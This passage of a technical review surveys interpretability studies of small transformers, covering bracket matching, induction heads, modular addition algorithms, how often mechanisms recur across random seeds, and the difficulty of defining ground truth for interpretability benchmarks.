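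Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head in three ways. They projected its queries and keys onto the few directions in which these vary most (singular value decomposition), replaced each query and key with the nearest of a limited set of typical ones (clustering), or moved all attention to the highest-scoring bracket. Only the first two methods need data to work out the simplification, and for these they used a sample of 1,000 training strings.

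Simplified models with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns. On new patterns and greater depths, their predictions diverged from the originals' and were usually less accurate, so a researcher who relied on them would have underestimated how well the originals generalise. Clustering would have led to the same underestimate. Moving all attention to the highest-scoring bracket reproduced the original predictions on new patterns, but was slightly more accurate than the originals at greater depths.

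The errors help to explain the divergence. When an original model made a mistake, its second head often attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. One of the main directions in the queries and keys separates odd from even depths, so depths that differ by two look similar along it. An eight-dimensional version made similar mistakes at depths seen in training, but also failed in many cases at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The few strongest directions may be enough to separate the depths in ordinary strings, but deeper strings may require finer distinctions that lie in the directions left out.

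Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. Simplifying one attention head hurt predictions of repeated words the most. The simplified model matched the original on 75% of those predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in a language it wasn't trained on.

### Depth, distance and the last open bracket

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for variables that probes can find but the model doesn't use. They studied two-layer, one-head models with widths of 16, 32 and 64, trained on Dyck-(20,10). The models correctly predicted at least 98.2% of closing brackets whose matching opening bracket was ten or more positions earlier.

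Sharma and colleagues tried to read three variables from the models: depth, distance and the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. Distance here means how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs. These are their results for the model of width 64:

| Variable | Like the training strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of last unmatched bracket (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
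| Depth (correlation) | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance (correlation) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

"Longer" and "deeper" are relative to the strings used to fit the probes, not those used to train the model. Sharma and colleagues describe all three variables as decodable, but the evidence for distance is weak. Even on strings like those used to fit it, the distance probe had a larger squared error than always guessing the average distance would have.

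To test which variables the model uses, they removed the directions that the probes had identified from the residual stream. Removing depth had almost no effect on accuracy. For distance, they removed different numbers of dimensions and compared the result with removing equally many random ones:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
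| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

The models depended heavily on attention to the last unmatched bracket. In models of width 64, the second head normally gave this bracket at least 98% of its attention. In four models trained on languages with more bracket types or greater depth, blocking attention to this bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, while blocking attention to a randomly chosen bracket lowered it by 1.4 points.

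Activation patching also pointed to the second head. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activations at the position where the model makes the prediction. Restoring them before the second attention layer did not help, so the bracket's type had not yet reached that position. Restoring them after the layer always corrected the answer, but this was guaranteed, because no later component moves information between positions and the rest of the computation therefore has to repeat the original run.

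These results do not show that the model ignores depth. The probes read the last layer's output, and the removal seems to have taken place there too. By then the second head has already found its bracket. Yao and colleagues' construction needs depth for that search but not afterwards, so removing it late would not harm the construction either.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the second head's queries and keys, its attention to the last unmatched bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information. But they removed at least eight dimensions at a time, and for this test they report no comparison with removing random directions.

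The stack-like attention in these models contrasts with what Wen and colleagues found, perhaps partly because of the number of bracket types. The solution with uniform attention uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth. Dyck-(2,4) has eight combinations, which fit easily into a width of 50, but Dyck-(20,10) has 200, far more than the 16 to 64 dimensions available. Attending to a single bracket avoids this problem, much as relation-based counting avoids needing a detector for every token. This explanation remains a conjecture, because Wen and colleagues tried at most three types, while Friedman and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues used at least 20.

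Even with 20 types, the mechanism varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues repeated the training with a few other seeds and describe the second head's role as stable. But in one run, the first attention layer specialised instead of the second, and the model was about as accurate. A first-layer head can use only the types and positions of brackets, because no earlier layer has computed their depth, so this model presumably doesn't follow Yao and colleagues' construction. Sharma and colleagues leave its mechanism as an open question.

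The same thing happened when Sharma and colleagues trained the architecture on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. All four seeds reached at least 99.2% accuracy. In three of the models, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked that attention in both layers.

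## Copying a repeated pattern with induction heads

In most of the bracket predictors that Sharma and colleagues studied, the second layer's head looked up an earlier bracket and copied its type. An induction head uses a similar lookup to continue a repeated pattern. After A B C A, for example, it predicts B. Elhage and colleagues discovered the mechanism in small attention-only transformers in 2021. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ablating induction heads weakened this ability in attention-only models, and the heads formed abruptly during training, just as the ability improved.

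### Marking each token with its predecessor

Suppose the input is a start token followed by A B C A. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The vector at B now contains both "B" and "preceded by A". In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token with these stored predecessors:

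| Token | start | A | B | C | A (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor written by the first head | – | start | A | B | C |
| Matches the current token? | no | no | yes | no | no |

If a match raises the attention score by 5, B receives about 97% of the attention. The head's OV circuit copies B, not the token before it, so B's logit rises.

The two heads are connected through the second head's keys. Let $x_j$ be the embedding at position $j$, and suppose the first head attends only to the previous token. If one ignores what the first head adds to the query, the second head gives position $j$ the score

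$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\, x_{j-1},$$

where $W_O^{(1)}$ and $W_V^{(1)}$ belong to the first head. The second term compares the current token with the predecessor of token $j$.

A one-layer model has only the first term, so the score from the last A to B depends on those two tokens and their positions, but not on what comes before B. The score is therefore the same in A B C D A, where the answer is B, and C B A D A, where the answer is D. A single head can find the earlier A, but copying from that position gives A rather than the token after it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes B and the second A as having no information in common until a first layer supplies it.

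One layer is enough if each token's embedding already includes the previous token's identity. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) used such embeddings in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, and their one-layer model could learn this method of copying.

### Predicting a Markov chain

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a version of the task in which the same token can be followed by different tokens. They trained transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Each training sequence had 100 tokens of two or three kinds and came from a new chain with randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence.

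If symbol $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times with a successor, and $j$ was that successor $c_{ij}$ times, the best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is approximately

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $k$ is the number of different symbols. With two symbols and three successes out of four, this is 4/6. An induction head that attends equally to every match computes the plain share, 3/4, which gets closer to the best estimate as the sequence grows.

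Edelman and colleagues wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer with one head per layer that computes what fraction of the time each symbol has followed the current one earlier in the sequence. They then trained two-layer attention-only models with a width of 16. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, as in the handwritten model. One-layer models never did much better than predicting each symbol by its overall frequency, even with eight times as much training.

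The two-layer models also went through a stage of predicting by overall frequency, and their loss stayed nearly level for a long time before it dropped again. When Edelman and colleagues used chains in which overall frequencies were uninformative, the models learned the full solution much faster, so the simpler solution probably delays the better one. Shortly before the second drop, the first layer tended to attend to tokens an odd number of positions back, such as three, although only the previous token is useful.

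Ten models trained with different seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the training data, went through the same stages at slightly different times. This is good evidence that the function recurs, but little evidence about where the heads form, because in a model with two layers of one head each, the previous-token head can form only in the first layer and the induction head only in the second. In the three-layer models of Musat and colleagues, the initial weights decide which two layers form the circuit. The boundaries between outcomes are sharp, so a small difference in the initial weights can move the circuit to other layers.

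### More heads than the task requires

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a transformer with two attention-only layers, eight heads per layer and a width of 64. Each input contains two labelled pictures and a third to classify. For example, the answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0, where the letters stand for pictures and the numbers for labels. The pictures show 50 kinds of handwritten characters, and each sequence uses two labels assigned at random from a set of five. The main model reached 99.99% accuracy and also worked with unfamiliar characters and label pairs.

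All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing head 3 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the seven weaker heads together could replace it, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Since removing one head at a time can hide how much a head contributes, Singh and colleagues also removed all the second-layer heads but one. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy and head 2 alone 75%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels shown.

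The model can learn the task without this redundancy. When Singh and colleagues kept only one of the eight second-layer heads active throughout training, the model learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly than with all eight.

Three heads in the first layer, numbers 1, 2 and 5, attended to the previous token. Each could supply at least one of the strongest induction heads with what it needed, and the strongest induction head could use any of the three. To find out what the first layer contributes, Singh and colleagues removed groups of its heads while preserving either the second layer's attention patterns or its values:

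| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Preserving the attention patterns limits the effect of the removal to what the second layer copies, while preserving the values limits it to where that layer attends. The previous-token heads thus help to find the right label, and the other five help to copy it. The standard account of an induction circuit has no role for these five heads.

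Singh and colleagues repeated their experiments with five sets of initial weights. They also changed the data order, which made little or no difference. With all five sets of weights, heads that attended more strongly to the right label also performed better on their own. But heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to be the strongest in every model.

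The first layer's output also varies between seeds in a way that attention patterns don't show. Singh and colleagues froze the trained first layer of one model and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when its initial weights came from the same seed as the first layer than when they came from a different seed. First layers from other seeds also contained previous-token heads, but those heads apparently wrote the previous token in directions that the new second layer was slower to learn to read.

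The number of induction heads also depends on the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 in models that have an extra component for copying, even though these models copy better. A head counts if it scores above 0.3 on a repeated random sequence, so the totals also depend on this threshold. The heads seem to form at a more consistent time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that this time varies little across three seeds in each of six training configurations.

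### Why the heads appear suddenly

Singh and colleagues trained a model that guesses between the two labels in its input for a long time before induction heads form. They attribute the sudden improvement to three steps that help only when combined: the first layer writes each token's predecessor, the induction head matches that predecessor with the current token, and the head copies the right label to the output.

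A simplified version of their argument represents the strength of each part by one number. Suppose the model succeeds when $abc = 1$ and has the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc.$$

If all three numbers are 0.1, the push to increase $a$ is only about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. Each part therefore improves very slowly while the others are weak, and progress speeds up once all three have grown.

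Singh and colleagues tested this in the transformer by fixing some activations at their ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. When they forced an induction head to attend to the right label, the model learned to copy it without a plateau. When they fixed only the first layer's attention to the previous token, the plateau remained. Fixing both the first layer's contribution and the copying step left only the matching step to learn, and the loss again fell more smoothly. These results held for all five sets of initial weights.

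Induction heads form later when the data has more kinds of character, which slows down the matching step, or more labels, which slows down the copying step. But in some of the repeated runs, models learned the task with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

### Memorised pairs and fixed positions

A model does not always need an induction head to predict a repeated pattern. If A is always followed by B in the training data, for example, the model can store the pair in its weights. Musat and colleagues point out that the induction rule still works after all the tokens are consistently renamed, while a memorised pair does not. Memorisation therefore does not help when the pairs change from one sequence to the next. Singh and colleagues prevented it by assigning new labels in each sequence, and Edelman and colleagues by using a new Markov chain for each one. Singh and colleagues also cite their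 earlier finding that in-context learning can disappear with further training.

Fixed positions allow another shortcut. Kawata and colleagues trained models to copy the token that followed a special trigger when the trigger appeared again. Each training sequence had $\ell$ irrelevant tokens before the first trigger and another $\ell$ between the answer and the second trigger. This puts the second trigger at position $T = 2\ell+3$ and the answer halfway, at position $(T+1)/2$. In `x x t o x x t`, where t is the trigger and o the answer, a model can copy from position 4 without locating the first trigger, but the same shortcut copies an irrelevant token in `x t o x x x t`.

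Kawata and colleagues show that the choice between the two solutions depends on how much $\ell$ varies. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with a given $\ell$, they measure the lack of variety by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, (q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\, (q_\ell/\ell)}.$$

If every sequence has the same $\ell$, then $R = 1$. If $\ell$ is equally likely to take any value from 10 to 19, $R$ is about 0.14, and for 10 to 109 it is about 0.04. The model learns the induction solution when $R$ is low and the positional shortcut when $R$ is high. It has to learn the shortcut separately for each length, but sequences of every length help it learn to look for the same trigger. With more distinct triggers, each one gets less of this training, so $R$ has to be lower for the model to learn the induction solution.

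The proof covers a simplified one-layer model in which each weight matrix receives a single large update. Kawata and colleagues report a similar change of mechanism under ordinary training, which suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on these simplifications. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) adds that when shortcuts are available, induction heads may never form, exist alongside other mechanisms, or disappear later in training.

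### Copying by elimination

Other solutions use the context correctly without the standard induction mechanism. When Singh and colleagues used only two labels, they sometimes found heads that attended to the wrong label. The model copies both labels from the context and then subtracts the wrong one, much as copy-suppression lowers a logit in the sorters. It can also learn the task with a head forced to attend only to the wrong label. Such a head gets a negative score on the standard measure of an induction head, attention to the right label minus attention to the wrong one, even though it helps produce the right answer.

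Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found a related solution to a different copying task. The input is two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model must output the other. For example, the correct output after A B A is B. The task has only six names and 60 possible sequences, and the models have a width of 8.

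A one-layer model with one head could only guess between the two names, but one with two heads was always right. The first head raised the logits of both names. The second mainly raised the correct name and lowered the other, so the wrong name's contributions roughly cancelled:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

This is consistent with the induction task needing two layers, because the names always occupy the same positions and the model does not have to track which token followed which.

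A two-layer model with one head per layer also solved the task, but differently. Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the inputs to the second head's queries, values and keys, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. The second head therefore used the first layer's output mainly through its queries and values, whereas the standard induction circuit connects its heads through keys. Adhikari describes only one model of each design, so it is unclear whether other seeds would lead to the same solutions.

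### Induction-like attention with random weights

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested how much of a mechanism training has to build inside the network. They trained only the token embeddings, positional embeddings and unembedding of two-layer transformers. The attention and feed-forward layers, with about 25 million weights, stayed frozen at their random initial values. In the copying task, the trained parts made up only about 2.4% of all weights.

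Zhong and Andreas trained these networks on four tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and recalling a value paired with a marker. With a width of 1,024, the networks reached a median accuracy of 100% on each task over ten initialisations. The median on the recall task was only 7.5% at a width of 16.

In the recall task, the input might be a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, and the answer would be 2. The final b is a separate token from the earlier b, so the network has to learn that the two correspond. In one trained network, a first-layer head attended from each value to its marker, and a second-layer head attended from the final b to the 2. This is the attention pattern of an induction circuit, although training never changed the heads' own weights.

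This works because a frozen head still assigns a score to any pair of vectors. Training can't change this scoring rule, but it can choose embeddings that produce useful scores. Zhong and Andreas argue that the embeddings steer the computation into a small set of directions in which the random network already performs the task. Their measurements partly support this. After the first layer, the ten strongest directions accounted for 30% of the variation in the recall networks, far more than the 1% expected if the variation were spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, but much less than the 84% in fully trained networks.

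An induction-like attention pattern is weak evidence about what training did to a head, because the same pattern can result from learned attention weights or from learned embeddings combined with random attention weights. In the second case, the frozen query and key matrices contain only random numbers. The full QK circuit includes the embeddings, so it could still reveal some of the learned structure, at least in the first layer.

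Zhong and Andreas show the pattern for one network and do not report an ablation of these heads. In a separate test, a transformer that weighted all earlier tokens equally got only about 18% of the recall answers right. Selective attention therefore seems necessary for the task, but the two heads in the example may not be the only ones responsible. Singh and colleagues also found redundant heads, which shows that a head can have a clear induction pattern and still be dispensable.

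Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training gradually develops the mechanisms already available in a random network or builds different ones.

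## How often mechanisms recur, and how many seeds it takes to know

The table sets the main cases side by side. A dash means that the researchers made no comparison.

| Case | What varied | Models | Test of sameness | What recurred | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer sorters, baseline lists (Urdshals and Urdshals) | Seed, of unspecified kind | 3 | Shape of the QK and OV circuits | Vocabulary-splitting | Exact number of blocks |
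| Two-layer sorters (Gatmiry and colleagues) | Initial weights | 100 per setting | Accuracy without the second attention layer | Need for the first attention layer | Need for the second |
| Histogram counters (Behrens and colleagues) | Design, embedding size, hidden neurons, seed | 5 per setting, 5,880 in all | Accuracy, plus a close look at a few models | Sizes at which each design succeeds | Accuracy of some small models |
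| Histogram programs (Lee and colleagues) | Seed | 5 | Answers to every possible input | Perfect accuracy | – |
| Bracket checker (Redwood Research) | Nothing | 1 | – | – | – |
| Bracket checkers (Li and colleagues) | Initial weights, data order, depth, heads, weight decay | 270 | Answers to 1,000 badly nested strings | The rule, in some designs | The rule in three-layer models |
| Bracket predictors, two types (Wen and colleagues) | Initial weights | 40 | Distance between attention patterns | High accuracy on familiar strings | Second-layer attention |
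| Bracket predictors, 20 types (Sharma and colleagues) | Seed | A few | Effect of blocking attention | Second head's role, in most runs | Layer that specialises, in one run |
| Markov-chain copiers (Edelman and colleagues) | Initial weights and training data | 10 | Stages of training | Order of the stages | Their timing |
| Label copiers (Singh and colleagues) | Initial weights, data order | 5 sets of weights | Ablation and attention | Link between a head's attention and its usefulness | Directions in which the first layer writes |

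The table can't rank the tasks by reliability because the tests differ too much. Wen and colleagues would have found their 40 models similar if they had compared accuracy on familiar strings. Tracing all five of Lee and colleagues' programs might reveal differences between them.

### Four levels of sameness

Two models can be the same in their:

- behaviour: they give the same output on every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data;
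- algorithm: they take the same steps, whichever parts carry them out;
- division of labour: corresponding parts carry out corresponding steps;
- weights: they contain the same numbers.

A mechanism combines the algorithm with the division of labour. Li and colleagues use a similar scale, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates what a system computes, the procedure it uses and its physical implementation. They aim to explain the first two and treat attention patterns as clues to them.

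How often the two-layer sorters learn the same mechanism depends on how closely they are compared. They all behave alike on random lists of the training length. On longer lists, and on some very rare lists of the training length, they fall into two groups that use different algorithms. Models in the two-stage group also differ in how they divide the work on small gaps, and no two models have the same weights. A researcher who tested only random lists of the training length would therefore wrongly conclude that the sorters all learn the same algorithm.

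Researchers can rarely check a model's behaviour on every possible input. Lee and colleagues could do this for their counting programs, but there are about $10^{20}$ ways to choose 16 different numbers from a vocabulary of 128. The evidence that two models behave alike therefore usually comes from testing them on a sample of inputs, and a sample drawn from the same distribution as the training data will miss differences that appear only outside that distribution.

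Comparing weights has the opposite problem, because it detects differences that don't matter. The eight heads of a layer can be arranged in 40,320 orders without changing the model's function, and the 128 hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer can be arranged in about $10^{215}$. But differences in weights can matter to someone who wants to move a part from one model to another, as Singh and colleagues did when they combined layers from different seeds. They don't matter to someone who only wants to know how the models copy.

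### Are there two ways to add on a clock?

A dispute over modular addition is largely about which level matters. The task is to add two numbers, starting again from zero at a fixed limit, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do this with a limit of 59 and reported two algorithms.

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$. Here $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$, and a model usually has several circles with different values of $k$. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and works out the answer from its direction. Their scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

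$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A Pizza model therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

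Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. Accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$ in the model they classified as Pizza, but did not depend on the difference in the Clock model. Zhong and colleagues also varied the mix of ordinary and uniform attention. Models with mostly uniform attention tended to learn Pizza, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn Clock. Wider models needed more ordinary attention to switch to Clock.

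Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network run the same algorithm. Instead of interpreting single neurons, they grouped all the first-layer neurons that share a value of $k$. Before ReLU, each neuron computes approximately $\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$, where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are learned. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

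$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

Every neuron in the group then depends on the same two numbers, the coordinates of the two points' sum, which is twice the Pizza midpoint. The phases were nearly always equal in networks with either type of attention. In a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, as in a Pizza model.

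The comparison of phases used 703 networks, which is the total for four designs according to the paper's main text but the number for each design according to its appendix. By one statistical distance, the distributions of preferred inputs for the two attention designs were about 0.02 apart, and each was about 0.1 from the distribution for a network that simply adds the embeddings. The 0.02 difference is statistically significant, so the two attention designs are very similar but not identical. Their similarity is more impressive because they also had different learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

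*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes Clock and Pizza models at a still more abstract level, as implementing an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons favours answers at a regular spacing, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. The paper acknowledges "low level differences" between the two kinds of model.

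The two sides examined some of the same published weights, so they disagree mainly about which differences between networks count as different algorithms. The newer work gives strong evidence against the claim that the attention layer of a Clock network outputs the sum of the angles. But the earlier distinction still predicted how a model would fail when reduced to one circle, so it captured a real difference between models. Neither account clearly covers every network. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of their one-layer models and 6% to 12% of their deeper ones, and left the rest for later study.

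Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that modular addition is no longer a counterexample to the universality hypothesis. Redescribing sorters or bracket checkers in a similar way could not remove the differences among them. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible inputs, and the disputed models answer them all correctly. But if two sorters give different answers on long lists, describing them as the same algorithm would not let a researcher predict their answers.

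### What a handful of seeds can show

If a share $p$ of seeds leads to a second solution, the probability that $n$ independent seeds all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. The two-stage solution appeared in 26% of two-layer sorters, so five seeds would all miss it with probability $0.74^5 \approx 0.22$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires ten seeds. For the same chance, a solution that occurs in 10% of seeds requires 29, and one that occurs in 1% requires 299.

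If $n$ seeds all give the same solution, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of all possible seeds that would give it is $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Seeds that all agree | Share of that solution is at least | Chance of missing a 26% alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 41% |
| 5 | 55% | 22% |
| 10 | 74% | 5% |
| 15 | 82% | 1% |
| 100 | 97% | Practically zero |

Even if five seeds all learn the same solution, almost half of all models could still learn a second one. The three baseline sorters of Urdshals and Urdshals don't rule out that well under half of such models split the vocabulary, though their results on similar lists make this unlikely.

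The calculation assumes independent runs, but the 15 models in each of Li and colleagues' designs are not independent, because they combine only five sets of initial weights with three data orders. If the initial weights alone decided the outcome, the 15 models would provide no more information than five.

The 26% is an estimate from 100 models, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 36%. For a 95% chance of seeing the two-stage solution at least once, 7 seeds are enough if the true share is at the top of that interval, and 16 if it is at the bottom. Testing whether a change in training affects the share takes far more seeds, about 60 in each condition to detect an increase from 26% to 50% with 80% probability.

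Extra seeds help only if the test can distinguish between the solutions. A thousand models trained to match brackets would all seem to follow the same rule if tested on strings like those in training, even if they had learned different ones.

### Success rates that split in two

Some of the largest samples of seeds come from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a 2025 preprint (revised February 2026) by Zhao, Qin and colleagues at Harvard. They trained transformers on two tasks and tested them on longer sequences than in training. In the counting task, which is different from the histogram task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, the model adds two long numbers and writes the answer's digits in reverse order, with markers that show which digits belong together.

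| | Counting | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds per model size | 250 | 200 |
| Longest training examples | 30 | 35 |
| Test length | 60 | 40 |
| Depths tried (at a width of 512) | 1 to 8 layers | 1 to 12 layers |
| Widths tried | 64 to 1,024, with 4 layers | 64 to 768, with 6 layers |

At many sizes, the models form two groups, one that usually succeeds on the longer sequences and one that usually fails, with few models in between. Because exact-match accuracy can exaggerate this split, Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any one symbol in the answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The two groups remained, though they were less distinct in the counting task.

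The smallest addition models all fail, and successful ones appear abruptly at three layers, or at two heads per layer in the experiments on width. Beyond that size, the share of successful models mostly grows gradually. The most common accuracy still jumps, because a small increase in the share can make success more common than failure. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see accuracy jump at a size where the chance of success has hardly changed. Using the same seed number at every size does not prevent this, because the same seed gives networks of different sizes unrelated initial weights.

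In the counting task, one-layer models of every width fail at length 60, although they are nearly perfect at length 30. About 25% of two-layer models fail, so someone who trained three of them would see no failures 42% of the time. None of the largest counting models fail, but some of the largest addition models still do.

In four-layer counting models, increasing the width first lowers the share of seeds that succeed and then raises it. The successful models keep improving as width increases, so average accuracy dips only because fewer seeds succeed. Reporting only the average over seeds would hide this, and few models score close to that average.

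Larger models can also differ more from one another. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per setting to turn English statements into questions, the task that Li and colleagues used to check their bracket results. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two grammatical rules, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so these models each applied one rule consistently, but not all applied the same one.

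Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour and did not work out the mechanisms. A split in behaviour shows that there are at least two kinds of solution, but the successful models may still differ from one another in how they work.

### What causes the variation

Researchers have tested several causes of variation separately, but rarely on the same task:

| Cause | Separate tests | Missing tests |
|---|---|---|
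| Initial weights | Two-layer sorting, bracket checking, label copying | Histogram counting, one-layer sorting |
| Data order | Bracket checking, label copying | Two-layer sorting, histogram counting |
| Data distribution | One-layer sorting, bracket checking, copying after a trigger | Choice of strategy in histogram counting |
| Width | Two-layer sorting, histogram counting, addition | Bracket checking |
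| Depth | Bracket checking, addition | Choice of strategy in histogram counting |
| Weight decay | Bracket checking | Thresholds between end states in one-layer sorting |

The evidence on data order is mixed. In the bracket checkers, data order mattered about as much as the initial weights. According to Zhao and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found the same in 2020 when they fine-tuned language models. But data order made little or no difference in Singh and colleagues' label copiers. Gatmiry and colleagues gave all their sorters the same lists in the same order, so the 26% applies to one stream of training data. Nobody has checked whether a different stream would produce a different share.

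Changes in design or data can outweigh both kinds of chance, as they did for the steered sorters and for the bracket checkers trained on altered data in *Patterning*. Chance matters most when training favours neither solution strongly. Two seeds at each of five widths may therefore reveal more solutions than ten seeds at one width, but estimating how common each solution is requires many seeds at the same setting.

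No cause has the same effect in every task. Greater width removes the sorters' two-stage solution and their ability to sort long lists, but the widest counting models are the most reliable. Greater depth helps with addition, but two-layer bracket checkers learn the Nested rule more often than three-layer ones. Li and colleagues note that earlier work also found the strongest preference for nested structure at intermediate depth. Weight decay favours different rules in networks of different depth, so the result of even a clean test of one cause may hold only in the setting tested.

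Zhao and colleagues used different learning rates for counting and addition, and a weight decay of 0.1 for counting but none for addition, so the tasks themselves may not explain why failures persist only in addition. Li and colleagues found that the number of heads made no significant difference, but they kept the embedding width at 64 and the total number of weights constant, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true of larger or smaller networks.

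A fuller experiment would be feasible. Three data distributions, three widths, three depths and three strengths of weight decay make 81 combinations. Training ten seeds of each would take 810 models, fewer than a sixth of the number that Behrens and colleagues trained to study counting.

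## Using these models as ground truth for interpretability tools

Anyone who builds an interpretability tool needs models on which to test it. If researchers already know how a model works, they can compare the tool's answer with what they know. Small trained transformers seem suitable because everyone knows how to sort a list or match brackets. But "ground truth" can refer to three different things:

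- the task's correct answer, such as the sorted list;
- the algorithm that a particular model runs to reach that answer;
- the parts of the network that run the algorithm.

The task specifies only the correct answer. Researchers have to work out which algorithm each trained model uses and which parts of the model carry it out, usually with the same kinds of tools that the benchmark is meant to test.

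### What a wrong answer key does

Suppose a benchmark tests whether tools can identify which attention layers a model needs, using 100 of Gatmiry and colleagues' two-layer sorters trained with the baseline settings. The designer has studied a single two-stage model and enters "both layers" as the answer for all 100. On average, 74 of these models sort just as well without the second attention layer, so a tool that gives the right answer for every model scores 26%, while a program that prints "both layers" without examining any model scores 100%. If the designer had studied a single-stage model instead, the correct tool would score 74%, and a program that always printed the answer for that model would score 100%.

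An answer key that names specific components can be wrong for some models even if they all run the same algorithm. In Singh and colleagues' main label-copying model, head 3 was the strongest of eight induction heads, but any of the eight could have taken that role. A key that names head 3 would therefore be right for only about one seed in eight.

Benchmark designers also can't use a textbook algorithm as the ground truth for what a model does. A standard program for matching brackets tracks nesting depth. Sharma and colleagues could read depth from their bracket predictors, but removing it late in the network hardly affected accuracy. A benchmark that expected tools to find depth there would reward them for finding information the model no longer needed.

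### Compiled transformers

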